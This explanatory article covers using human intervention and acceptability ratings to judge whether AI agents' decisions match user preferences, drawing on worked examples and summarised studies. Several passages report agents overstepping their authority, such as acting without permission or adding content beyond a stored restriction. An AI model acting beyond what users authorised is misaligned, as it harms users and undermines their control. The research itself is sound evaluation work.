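# Using human judgements of intervention to evaluate whether an AI system's decisions match user preferences

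## What people are asked to rate, and what the ratings are meant to show

AI systems now make decisions for their users when they book travel, buy goods, answer messages and move files, often with nobody checking each step. Whether a decision suits the user is hard to verify, because two people can make the same request and want different things. One way to find out is to show people a decision and ask whether it was acceptable, or whether they would have intervened by stopping it, changing it or taking over. Researchers treat the answers as evidence of how well the system's choices match the user's preferences.

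The method belongs to research on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles on the subject and found that definitions of the term were diverse and often shallow. Explaining what a rating measures requires a more definite target, which a small invented case provides.

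### A flight, a train and two sets of weights

An assistant has to book its user a flight or a train to another city. It scores each option from 0 to 1 on three considerations, and higher scores are better for the user.

| | Low cost | Low emissions | Speed | Total, learned weights | Total, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Train | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
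| Learned weights | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| User's true weights | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | | |

The two bottom rows hold value weights, which are numbers that represent how much each consideration counts in a person's choices. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) similarly defines a weight as the relative importance of a value to an agent, but also lets a weight stay indeterminate. This is realistic, because many people have no settled view of how many hours a tonne of carbon is worth. Learned value weights are the system's estimates. A developer might obtain them by fitting a logistic regression to people's choices, as *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) did for plans to repair harm.

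The assistant multiplies each option's scores by their weights and adds up the results. With its learned weights, the flight totals 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 and the train 0.55, so it books the flight. With the user's true weights, the flight totals 0.47 and the train 0.68. Emissions account for a little over two-thirds of the reversal. The flight scores 0.8 lower than the train on emissions, which reduces its total relative to the train's by 0.16 with the assistant's weights and by 0.40 with the user's.

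The shortfall of a choice is how much worse it is than the best available option, by a given set of weights. By the user's true weights, the flight has a shortfall of 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21. By the learned weights, its shortfall is zero, so the assistant cannot discover the mistake by checking its own arithmetic. It needs outside information, and a human rating is one possible source.

The weighted sum assumes that a good score on one consideration can make up for a bad score on another, which is wrong for a user who has resolved never to fly. The size of a shortfall also depends on how someone chose to scale the scores. Nobody ever observes a user's true weights, and we can specify them here only because the case is invented. In practice the rating has to substitute for them, and how well it does so depends a good deal on the question people are asked.

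### The kinds of question

The sample wordings about the flight are illustrations, not items from a published questionnaire.

The simplest question to ask is whether people agree with a decision, such as "Do you agree with the decision to book the flight?" Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an agent to speak for them on resuscitation, took them through five medical scenarios and looked at whether they agreed with its decisions. A "no" shows what the person wanted if the only options were to resuscitate or not. But if an assistant chose from forty itineraries, a "no" doesn't show which one the user would have preferred, or by how much. Users with shortfalls of 0.01 and 0.21 can give the same answer. A "yes" may also come from someone who had no view and was happy to go along.

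Some researchers ask about the system as a whole. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped build agents to represent their preferences, with energy decisions as one use, and interviewers asked them, "How well do you think your agent represents you now?" An answer covers everything the agent might do, so nobody can trace it to one booking.

An acceptability question sets a lower bar: "Is this booking good enough to let stand?" In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 annotators accept or reject 8,000 responses from AI agents that offer help unasked. Annotators could accept a response only if it was useful, grounded in evidence, well timed and suitable in scope, so they could reject it for failing any of the four. More important for preferences, Pei and colleagues note that the verdicts do not rank acceptable alternatives by usefulness. If the user would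 accept either the flight or the train, an assistant that always booked the flight would get a perfect acceptability score while falling 0.21 short of the better option every time.

Even the answer options can blur the difference between what a user accepts and what a user prefers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants marked each action that an assistant had executed as "Fine with it," "Not what I wanted," or "Not sure." Including "Not sure" is useful because some weights are indeterminate. But the first two options overlap, since the user who preferred the train but can live with the flight could truthfully tick both.

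Researchers try to capture strength of feeling with a graded intervention question, such as "If you saw this booking before it went through, how likely would you be to step in?", answered from 1 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly). The answer is an intervention rating, and it depends on both the shortfall and the effort of stepping in. *MILE* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from being corrected, models a person as taking over only if their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do, by a margin that depends on the effort of taking over. The user with a shortfall of 0.21 might switch to the train if that takes one tap, but let the flight stand if it takes an hour on the phone. The shortfall above which a person thinks intervening is worth the trouble is their intervention threshold. Because thresholds differ, the same answer of 2 may come from a user who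 barely minds the flight or from one who minds it but hates waiting on the phone.

The wording can make this worse if it doesn't specify the kind of intervention. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) sorts human interventions into levels by the mental effort they take. At the lowest level, a person mainly monitors the system and decides when it should resume. At the next level, they control it in detail or modify its output. Raters who read only "step in" may have different levels in mind.

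A last kind of question offers a choice of what the system should have done. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave annotators an instruction, some context and a proposed action, with four possible responses:

- act now;
- ask for permission, where the action is clear but the user should approve it first;
- request a missing fact;
- refuse, for a reason other than missing permission or information, such as harm.

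An assistant might ask "Shall I book this flight?" or "Which day do you travel?" Many questionnaires count both as "ask", although the assistant lacks permission in the first case and a fact in the second.

This format largely measures permission, which is separate from preference. Pochampally built 12 pairs of scenarios in which only the instruction changed, while the context and the action stayed the same. In one pair, the assistant moves a meeting to 3 PM after the user either told it to or only asked it to review the calendar. Across the pairs, the change in instruction reduced the share of "act" votes from 80.6% to 52.8%, although the action was no worse. Similarly, a user who asked only to hear the travel options could object to an unrequested train booking even though its shortfall is zero, and another could want to approve the flight first simply because the ticket is non-refundable.

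A user who simply says "no" to an agent's decision may object to the decision itself or to the agent having the authority to make it, and some researchers have tried to separate the two. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used separate questionnaire items for which AI advisor people would consult and which they would let act on their behalf, with "None of them" as an option for both. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students using a general-purpose agent, and one of its research questions was whether dissatisfaction comes from errors in the output or from the agent exceeding its authority.

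### Who answers, and when

A third-party rater judges a decision made for someone else, who may be real or only described. Pochampally's annotators were three computer science students reading invented scenarios, and he describes their majority label as an informed reference point, not a measure of what users in general prefer. The flight example shows why this caution is needed. Suppose the rater's own weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the rater sees only the prices, times and emissions, they will sincerely approve of the flight, but their approval will reflect their own preferences. To judge for the user, the rater would need to know that this user cares most about emissions, and then set their own priorities aside.

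Users don't have this gap, but they may still be answering about something that never happened. Saying "I would step in" to a described booking takes little effort, whereas actually intervening requires the person to notice the problem in time and act on it. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded real interventions by 20 people as they worked through 400 web tasks with an AI agent. The log marks each point at which someone paused or overrode the agent, so it shows whether the person intervened at each step but contains no graded ratings.

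Real interventions don't purely reflect preference either. Guo and colleagues found that people intervened over preferences, such as when the agent ignored a price limit, but also for other reasons, such as when it got stuck in a loop or could not handle a captcha. In the situation *MILE* describes, the person must take over before seeing what the robot does, so the intervention reflects a prediction. A user might therefore take over from an assistant that was about to book the train the user wanted.

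Reviewing a decision after the fact falls between imagining an intervention and actually intervening. In the permission-policy study, for example, people judged actions that had already been carried out, so the decisions were real but it was too late to prevent them.

### Graded answers and agreement between raters

The answers 1 to 4 form an ordinal scale, which ranks them but doesn't guarantee that the step from "certainly not" to "probably not" equals the step from "probably" to "certainly". An average of 2.5 is therefore hard to interpret, and a 4 can't be read as twice the shortfall of a 2.

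When several people rate the same items, researchers usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how far raters give the same answer to the same item, corrected for chance. The correction matters because people who mostly say "act" will often coincide without looking at the scenario. For two raters the common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they gave the same answer, and p_e is the share expected if each had kept their own overall mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

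For example, two of Pochampally's annotators, A and B, chose "act" in 73 and 61 of 156 scenarios, respectively, and agreed on whether to act in 78.2%. By chance, both would choose "act" in 0.468 × 0.391 = 18.3% of scenarios and both would choose something else in 0.532 × 0.609 = 32.4%, for a total chance agreement of 50.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.782 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.558.

Kappa drops when one answer dominates. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), annotators marked which of 56 steps by a coding agent called for an interruption. One flagged 8 steps and another flagged 6, with 3 in common. They therefore gave the same answer on 48 of the 56 steps, or 86%, which is higher raw agreement than in the previous example. But two people who flag so few steps would agree on 78% of them by chance, so kappa is only 0.349.

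Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters. It is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed within items and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the answers were pooled and paired at random. For Modgil's three annotators, D_o was 0.2738 and D_e was 0.2874, which gives an alpha of 0.047, barely above chance. *Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents in a game, cites the conventional thresholds of 0.667, the minimum for tentative conclusions, and 0.800. Pochampally's three annotators fell below both thresholds, with an alpha of 0.543 on whether to act and 0.437 across all four responses.

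When answers are graded, the choice of measure can change how much raters appear to agree. Basic kappa treats each grade as a separate category, so a 3 against a 4 counts as much as a 1 against a 4. Alpha can take the order of the grades into account, and *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) uses the ordinal version for grades from 0 to 3. Suppose two raters judge four bookings on the 1-to-4 scale, one answering 1, 2, 3, 4 and the other 2, 1, 4, 3. They never give the same grade, and chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is −0.33. But their grades are never more than one step apart. The average squared distance within a booking is 1, against 2.86 for random pairs from the eight answers, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.86 = 0.65. Kappa on an intervention scale may therefore be low even when the raters' judgements are close.

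Raters can agree closely and still be wrong about the user. For example, three raters who all value speed will agree about the flight, even if the user has other priorities.

### Two opposite senses of "intervention"

Researchers who study oversight, such as Guo and colleagues and Modgil, use "intervention" to mean a person interrupting or overriding a system. Researchers who study proactive assistants use the same word for help the system gives without being asked. For Pei and colleagues, this includes sending a reminder. In *ProACT* (2026), an intervention is an agent speaking up in a group conversation before anyone has asked it to, and in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), it is an AI system recommending a move to a chess player. ("Value" in that title refers to expected outcomes in the game, not to what the player cares about.) It is clearer to use "intervention"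 only for what the person does and to call the system's unrequested help "initiative".

Readers are most likely to misunderstand the compound terms. Pochampally defines under-intervention as acting where the annotators would not have acted, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 54.8% of such cases. Someone familiar with the literature on proactive assistants would naturally take "under-intervention" to mean that the agent helped too little, which Pei and colleagues label "Inaction" or "Insufficient". An assistant that buys the plane ticket without authority under-intervenes by Pochampally's definition, but an annotator using Pei and colleagues' scheme would mark the purchase "Excessive".

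## What a wish to intervene implies about a person's preferences

Whether a user intervenes depends on how far the AI system's decision falls short of what they prefer and how much effort intervening takes. In the simplest model, the user intervenes when the shortfall outweighs the effort.

In the flight example, let c be the effort of switching to the train, on the same scale as the totals. By the user's true weights, keeping the flight gives them 0.47 and switching gives them 0.68 − c. Switching is better if c is less than 0.21, the flight's shortfall. In this simple model, a person intervenes when the shortfall exceeds the effort of intervening, so that effort is their intervention threshold.

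An intervention puts a lower limit on the shortfall but doesn't measure it. If switching costs 0.05, a user who switches has a shortfall above 0.05, but it could be 0.06 or 0.60. A user who does nothing has a shortfall of 0.05 or less. Both conclusions require knowing the cost of switching.

### Origins in expected utility

The model comes from work on when software should act without being asked. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated this as a problem of expected utility, in which the best action has the highest average utility across its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read emails as the user opened them and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar or wait, and the user either wanted the calendar or didn't. This gives four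 outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the calendar. Acting and waiting have equal expected utility at a threshold probability, which Horvitz calls p*. Solving for it gives:

p* = L / (L + G)

L is what the user loses if LookOut opens an unwanted calendar, and G is what they gain if it opens a wanted one, in each case compared with waiting. With L = 0.3 and G = 0.6, LookOut should act when p is above one-third.

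The threshold shifts with the situation. An unwanted calendar does more harm to someone concentrating on another task, which increases L and therefore p*. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which increases G and lowers p*. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the threshold directly, and Horvitz points out that setting it directly implies some underlying utilities. But the threshold only determines the ratio of L to G, since a loss of 0.1 and a gain of 0.2 would also give one-third.

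Horvitz's threshold governs the system's initiative, but the same reasoning works for a user who is watching an assistant and deciding whether to stop it. Let p be the probability that the assistant is about to make the wrong booking, and s the shortfall if it does. The user loses c by stepping in, whether or not the booking is wrong, so L is c, G is s − c, and p* is c/s. With c = 0.10 and s = 0.21, the user should step in if they think the chance of a wrong booking is above 48%. If they are certain it is wrong, the rule reduces to stepping in when s exceeds c.

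### Override thresholds in shared control

Engineers have derived comparable thresholds for machines that switch between human and automatic control. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds the possibility that a person who should take over fails to. It calls the probability of a successful takeover the override propensity, p. Under automatic control, an override is worthwhile only if the expected benefit of human control is at least h/p, where h is the burden that taking over places on the person.

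Dividing by p matters because the person bears the burden of intervening even if the takeover fails. If the burden of a phone call to change a booking is 0.10 and the call works half the time, the user's threshold is 0.20. If the call works 40% of the time, the threshold is 0.25, and a user with a shortfall of 0.21 should leave the flight alone.

There is also an upper limit on the saving, a/(1 − p), where a is the machine's own switching cost. Above this limit, it is better for the machine to agree to a handover than for the person to override it. An override can satisfy both limits only if p is at least h/(h + a). Banik and Hovakimyan set h to 0.3 and a to 0.2, so the minimum p is 0.6. They tested the policy on a simulated drone descending to a target altitude, with a simulated human whose propensity followed a preset schedule. Over 1,000 runs, the policy's average cost was 40.5, compared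 with 43.2 when the human always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. These are savings of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A cruder rule, which gave the human control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had the highest average cost, 55.3.

This model has limited use for evaluating preferences, because it gives the human and the machine the same cost function. The human may be better at flying the drone but can't want it to go somewhere else, whereas the flight example is entirely about a difference in preferences. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p as the share of opportunities in which the person took over, which has a related weakness. A low share could mean that the person was tired or too trusting, or that the machine was doing what they wanted.

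### A graded answer

People don't switch from "no" to "yes" at an exact shortfall, and an intervention rating has more than two answers. The ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ranked answers, deals with both:

P(rating at least k) = logistic((shortfall − threshold k) / noise)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Each answer above the lowest has its own threshold, and noise represents how much a person's answers vary for the same shortfall. If the shortfall equals threshold k, the person answers k or higher half the time.

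Suppose Ana and Ben both have the true weights from the flight example, so that the flight has a shortfall of 0.21 for each of them, and both have noise of 0.05. Ana doesn't mind making changes, and her threshold for answering at least 3 ("probably") is 0.10. Her probability of doing so is logistic(0.11/0.05) = 0.90. Ben hates making changes and his threshold is 0.30, so his probability is logistic(−0.09/0.05) = 0.14. If their other thresholds lie 0.08 on either side, their answers are distributed as follows:

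| Would you step in? | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1, certainly not | 2% | 55% |
| 2, probably not | 8% | 31% |
| 3, probably | 25% | 11% |
| 4, certainly | 65% | 3% |

The assistant made the same mistake about Ana and Ben, but a researcher who saw only the answers might conclude that it understood Ben and misunderstood Ana.

Several ratings from the same person can separate the weights from the thresholds, at least in part. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate a second booking with a shortfall of 0.11. Ana's probability of answering 3 or 4 drops from 0.90 to 0.55, and Ben's from 0.14 to 0.02. For both of them, the odds fall by a factor of about 7.4, which is e^(0.10/0.05). If each person's threshold is the same for both bookings, it cancels out, and the change in odds depends only on the change in shortfall and the noise. The threshold would differ between bookings if one could be changed with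 a tap and the other required a phone call.

Signal detection theory similarly separates a person's sensitivity, which is their ability to distinguish a signal from noise, from their criterion, which is the amount of evidence they require before responding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this to people who make decisions with AI assistance, and argues that measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI don't show whether the interface's design has shifted the criterion. Intervention ratings have the same problem, since a redesigned booking screen could change the ratings without changing any booking.

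### Mistakes that nobody corrects

The converse error is to assume that a decision the user let stand matched their preferences. Suppose the user's true weights are 0.4 for cost, 0.35 for emissions and 0.25 for speed. The flight then totals 0.58 and the train 0.615. The assistant, using its learned weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, still wrongly books the flight, but the shortfall is only 0.035. A user with a threshold of 0.10 lets the booking stand. In the graded model, they would answer 3 or 4 only 21% of the time.

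The assistant has still underestimated the weight on emissions by a wide margin, and the error could lead to a worse choice on another trip. Suppose a cheap flight scores 0.9 on cost, 0 on emissions and 0.5 on speed, while a train scores 0.45, 1 and 0.5. Under the learned weights, the flight scores 0.60 overall and the train 0.575, so the assistant prefers the flight. Under the true weights, the flight scores 0.485 and the train 0.655. The shortfall is 0.17, and the user would now probably object. A run of accepted bookings may therefore show only that the options so far didn't expose the error.

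Some methods for training machines from interventions use this weaker interpretation of a person not intervening. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes one called Expert Intervention Learning, which assumes that wherever the human driver didn't take over, they found the system's driving acceptable, but not necessarily the same as how they would have driven.

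### What else moves the threshold

A user's threshold for intervening depends partly on how much effort it takes compared with what is at stake. Scores from 0 to 1 obscure this because the same difference in score can be worth more in one case than in another. Suppose the full range is worth €100 to a user on a short trip and €1,000 on a long one, and that intervening takes an hour on the phone, which they would pay €20 to avoid. Their threshold is 0.20 for the short trip and 0.02 for the long one, so they could object to a shortfall of 0.05 on the long trip and ignore one of 0.15 on the short trip.

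*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that in signal detection theory, too, the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. It adds that a person working with a warning system should use two criteria, one when the system has raised an alert and one when it hasn't, and should be readier to respond when there is an alert. By the same logic, a user should be readier to step in when an assistant has flagged a booking as uncertain, so ratings of flagged and unflagged bookings can't be compared directly.

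Being able to reverse a decision can make a user less or more inclined to intervene, depending on when the researcher asks. If a ticket is refundable until tomorrow, the user has little reason to stop the purchase, because they can fix it later. When asked afterwards, the same user may readily say they would change it, because changing it is easy. With a non-refundable ticket, objecting is useful only before the purchase, so a low intervention rating afterwards may just mean that the user sees no point in objecting.

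People may also doubt that their correction would be an improvement. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that the train would be better than the flight by 0.21, and a 30% chance that it would be worse by the same amount, perhaps because of delays. The expected gain from switching is 0.7 × 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.084. If the act of switching carries a loss of 0.10, they should keep the flight. This doubt raises the threshold for switching from 0.10 to 0.10/(0.7 − 0.3) = 0.25.

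All of this assumes that people judge each decision separately. *RLIF* (2023) tested a method for training robots from interventions, using simulated experts who stepped in when the robot's action fell short by more than a threshold. Robots learned more from these experts than from experts who intervened at random, especially when the experts were bad at the task. The timing of an intervention is therefore informative if real people behave like the simulated experts.

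In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. They tended to take over after the robot's expected success had levelled off or fallen. The robot's individual actions were about as good at those moments as at others, when judged against a separately trained reference policy. The researchers then built a simulated supervisor that was more likely to intervene when progress stalled. Tests with it ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people, and it did better than simulated supervisors that reacted to single actions or intervened at random. However, the researchers had tuned it on real intervention data, and eight participants is a small sample.

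The human corrections were often poor. When scored with the reference policy, the actions the robot eventually learned were at least as good as the human corrections in the same situations. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to people solving the task differently, for example by grasping an object from the other side. An intervention is therefore weak evidence that the person had a better option, and people have some reason to doubt their own corrections.

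These participants were judging competence at a shared task, so the results may not carry over to a single booking that weighs the user's preferences wrongly. The results are more relevant to assistants that work through many steps. A user might tolerate three mediocre searches and then take over at the fourth, even though it is no worse than the others. A rater who sees only the fourth search would have no reason to object.

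### Beliefs about what the system could have done

A person can compare the system's choice only with the best option they believe was available. A user who doesn't know the train was sold out may object strongly to a flight that was the best the assistant could do. A user who has never heard of the train may be content with a flight that falls short by 0.21.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that this affects everything users tell a system about what they want. In their example, a user asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch the ladder, climb up and take the good leaves from the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow the plan. But the plan suggests that the user wants good leaves, which the request for tea left out. It also includes the ladder, which the user probably doesn't care about. To separate the two, the robot has to work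 out what result the user expected and then ask the user which parts of it matter. Asking "Is tea all you need?" wouldn't help, because users leave out whatever they take for granted, such as that the tea will contain water.

Corrections are also ambiguous. "You should have taken the train via Lyon" may express a preference for low emissions, a preference for a stop in Lyon, or a belief that no direct train exists.

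*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether beliefs about a system's abilities change the preferences people state. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. In the paper's example, two roads lead to the same place, one short but along a cliff edge and the other longer but safe. Someone who trusts the driver completely should prefer the cliff road, and someone who doesn't should prefer the long one, even if the two people care equally about time and safety.

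The researchers recruited 259 people online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the rules and overtaking safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In one clip of each pair, the car drove faster but left little margin for error, and in the other it drove more slowly and cautiously. After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence.

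People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the safe drive did (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). The paper calls the effect small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta here is the chance that a random member of the crash group answered more cautiously than a random member of the safe group, minus the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash group and p = 0.847 for the safe group).

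The study provides reasonable evidence that beliefs matter, but it probably doesn't show how much they matter in ordinary use. It compares two groups whom the researchers had pushed in opposite directions, and the analysis leaves out more than 40% of the recruits and every answer given with less than extreme confidence. Participants also knew that their answers were meant to improve the car, which encouraged them to think about its future behaviour. When people give an intervention rating, they judge a decision already presented to them, so beliefs about future performance may affect the rating less.

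Preferences that take account of a system's limits are not necessarily distorted. Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding cliffs, and trained it on the preferences of artificial raters. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was higher with a rater who knew this (−7.36) than with one who assumed flawless movement (−8.45). But a researcher who wants to estimate someone's weights has to know which kind of agent the person had in mind. A user who accepts the flight because they expect the assistant to mishandle a rail connection hasn't revealed that they care little about emissions.

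### Whether acceptable is good enough

If ratings mostly show whether a decision was good enough to let stand, perhaps that is all an evaluation should ask for. A philosophical argument in this direction comes from van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, who write about robots that continue to learn after people start using them. They argue that no such robot can be fully aligned with human values, for four reasons:

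- whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone;
- a short list of values leaves too much open, and a long one contains conflicts;
- values change over time;
- engineers may be unable to teach a machine the values in all their complexity.

Some misalignment will therefore remain whatever developers do. Closer alignment doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour either, since a robot that is right about almost everything may still do one intolerable thing. On this view, the useful question is when the remaining misalignment is acceptable. Van Lier's group compares the problem to building a playground, where children will inevitably fall and the builder's job is to make falls rare and limit the harm they do.

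They set three conditions. The remaining risk must have credible limits that account for the severity and reversibility of the harm as well as its likelihood. Someone must be able to publicly justify the risk and who bears it. And people must be able to revise the judgement as circumstances change.

With these conditions, an evaluator who asks about each decision separately might catch a serious mistake that the average shortfall doesn't reveal. An assistant's shortfall could average 0.02 over a hundred bookings even if one of them was a disastrous, non-refundable mistake.

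But the argument supports acceptability as a minimum, not as the target. Van Lier and colleagues require developers to reduce risks as far as reasonably possible before anyone accepts the remaining risk. Full alignment is impossible, but that doesn't justify stopping at the first acceptable result, just as the certainty of some falls doesn't justify leaving out the soft ground. They also warn that minor risks can accumulate. In the booking example, if we can add shortfalls across trips, six accepted flights with a shortfall of 0.035 each are as bad for the user as one with a shortfall of 0.21.

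The threshold model gives another reason not to aim only for acceptance. A user lets a small shortfall stand because correcting it would take effort, but the assistant could often have chosen the better option in the first place with no extra effort. The user's tolerance reflects how hard the mistake is to fix, not how hard it was to avoid. An evaluation that aimed only for acceptance would also reward developers for making corrections harder. If a cancellation process became so tedious that Ana's threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.30, her chance of answering 3 or 4 would fall from 0.90 to 0.14, and the assistant would appear to have improved.

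Van Lier and colleagues also distinguish acceptance from acceptability, because people may accept a technology when they lack information or a realistic alternative. By that standard, acceptability ratings measure acceptance. Whether a rated decision was acceptable depends partly on what the rater knew and what alternatives they had.

Their argument concerns moral values and risks to society, and they explicitly set individual preferences aside, so it applies to travel bookings only by analogy. For some preferences, acceptability may be the most anyone can aim for. A user whose weights are indeterminate may have no best option among several reasonable itineraries. In that case, an assistant that avoids itineraries the user would reject has done about as well as it can.

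## Ratings by people who judge on someone else's behalf

A third-party rater judging the flight booking won't have to take a flight that falls short of what the user wanted, or spend an hour on the phone changing it. The rater has to imagine both, usually from a few lines of description. Researchers use such raters because they are easy to recruit and can all judge the same decisions, whereas real users each have their own trips to book.

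### Thousands of verdicts, one opinion each

Pei and colleagues collected their 8,000 acceptability ratings on 400 scenarios about 50 invented people. In each scenario, four to six events arrive one at a time in one person's email, calendar or other apps and gradually reveal a need that nobody asks the agent to meet. The agent can search the person's files and databases before it takes one action or does nothing. The researchers stopped the scenarios at different points and collected 800 responses from each of ten models.

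Annotators saw the events so far, what the agent had looked up, what it did and what happened as a result. The standard was "grounded, useful help with appropriate timing and scope", and they had to accept inaction when holding back was right. If they rejected an action, they also marked whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much.

The annotators accepted 55% of all responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest acceptance rate, at 72.88%, and GPT-OSS-20B the lowest, at 30.38%. Of the 3,575 rejections, 61.20% were for initiative that was premature, excessive or both. Part of the difference between models is how often they hold back. At 623 points where annotators judged both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted 29 percentage points more often, and its acceptance rate was 15 points lower.

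Any careful reader should agree with some of these verdicts. In one family scenario, a stored permission allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, which the annotator marked as excessive. Whether a reminder came too early is more debatable, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline response could be useful to one user and intrusive to another.

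The 61.20% figure also depends on how the researchers built the scenarios. They instructed the language model that wrote the scenarios to include at least one point where helping would be premature and a later one where it would be too late. They then sampled early and late points about equally. Agents therefore had plenty of chances to act too soon, so the figure doesn't measure how often assistants overstep in daily life.

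A more basic limitation is that only one annotator judged each response. Pei and colleagues gave the annotators a shared briefing and a practice run, but inter-rater agreement can't be calculated from one verdict per response. The only paired judgements come from an earlier stage, when two reviewers voted to approve, revise or reject each scenario. They cast the same vote on 230 of the 400 scenarios (57.5%), no more than the 59.9% expected if all the votes had been paired at random. The reviewers were judging the quality of the scenarios rather than whether an agent's response was acceptable, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the verdicts would have been consistent.

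The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the same annotator judged every model's responses to a given scenario, so a strict annotator lowered all the scores. Annotators accepted 58.88% of responses in household scenarios and 50.88% in social ones, but this gap could reflect who rated each kind of scenario. Careless verdicts would also pull every score towards 50%. If annotators gave the wrong verdict one time in ten, a model whose true acceptability was 80% would score 74%.

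### Why matching the raters proves little

Pochampally gave every scenario to all three of his annotators, which makes it possible to measure their agreement. Of his 156 scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs. He wrote the two versions of each pair to differ in one feature:

- whether the user asked for the action;
- how costly a mistake would be;
- whether the user can undo the action;
- whether other people will see the result.

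The annotators judged whether the user's instruction gave the agent enough authority to take a proposed action. They chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. They were unpaid and worked separately, each judging the cases in a different random order, and didn't see any model's answers.

All three annotators chose the same response in 79 scenarios, only two agreed in 70, and all three differed in 7. Their alpha was 0.543 on whether to act and 0.437 across the four responses. The upper limits of the 95% intervals, 0.640 and 0.518, are both below the 0.667 minimum. One annotator gave the highest confidence rating to 155 of the 156 scenarios, while another averaged 3.3 out of 5.

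Pochampally scored ten models against the majority response. To test whether a high score requires good judgement, he wrote a simple keyword rule. If a scenario contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information, the rule's answer is to request the missing fact. Otherwise, if one of 14 risk words appears outside the user's instruction, the answer is to ask for permission. In all other cases, the answer is to act. The table compares the rule with the models that scored highest on each measure.

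| | Agreement with the annotators' majority | Pairs in which the answer moved as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 69.1% | 9 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 22 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 34 of 48 |
| Annotators' own votes | – | 20 of 48 |

The rule agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, although it takes no account of what the user asked for or what could go wrong. Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, to show that such a rule could agree this often. A model with a high agreement score could therefore be working the same way, although the result doesn't show that any model does.

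A hypothetical pair of scenarios shows how the rule can score so well. Suppose an assistant is about to buy a train ticket, which is refundable in one scenario and non-refundable in the other. If the raters would let it buy both tickets, an assistant that ignores the refund terms and buys both matches them each time. If they would want it to ask before buying the non-refundable ticket, that assistant still matches them on the refundable one.

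In Pochampally's data, the first case was much more common. For what the user asked, how serious a mistake would be and whether the action could be undone, the majority judgement switched from acting to not acting in a net of one pair each. For visibility to others, there was no net change. A system could ignore all four features and still agree with the annotators almost as often. It could get most of its score by distinguishing scenarios that differ in many ways at once, such as deleting files and posting a photo, and words that signal risk are often enough to do that.

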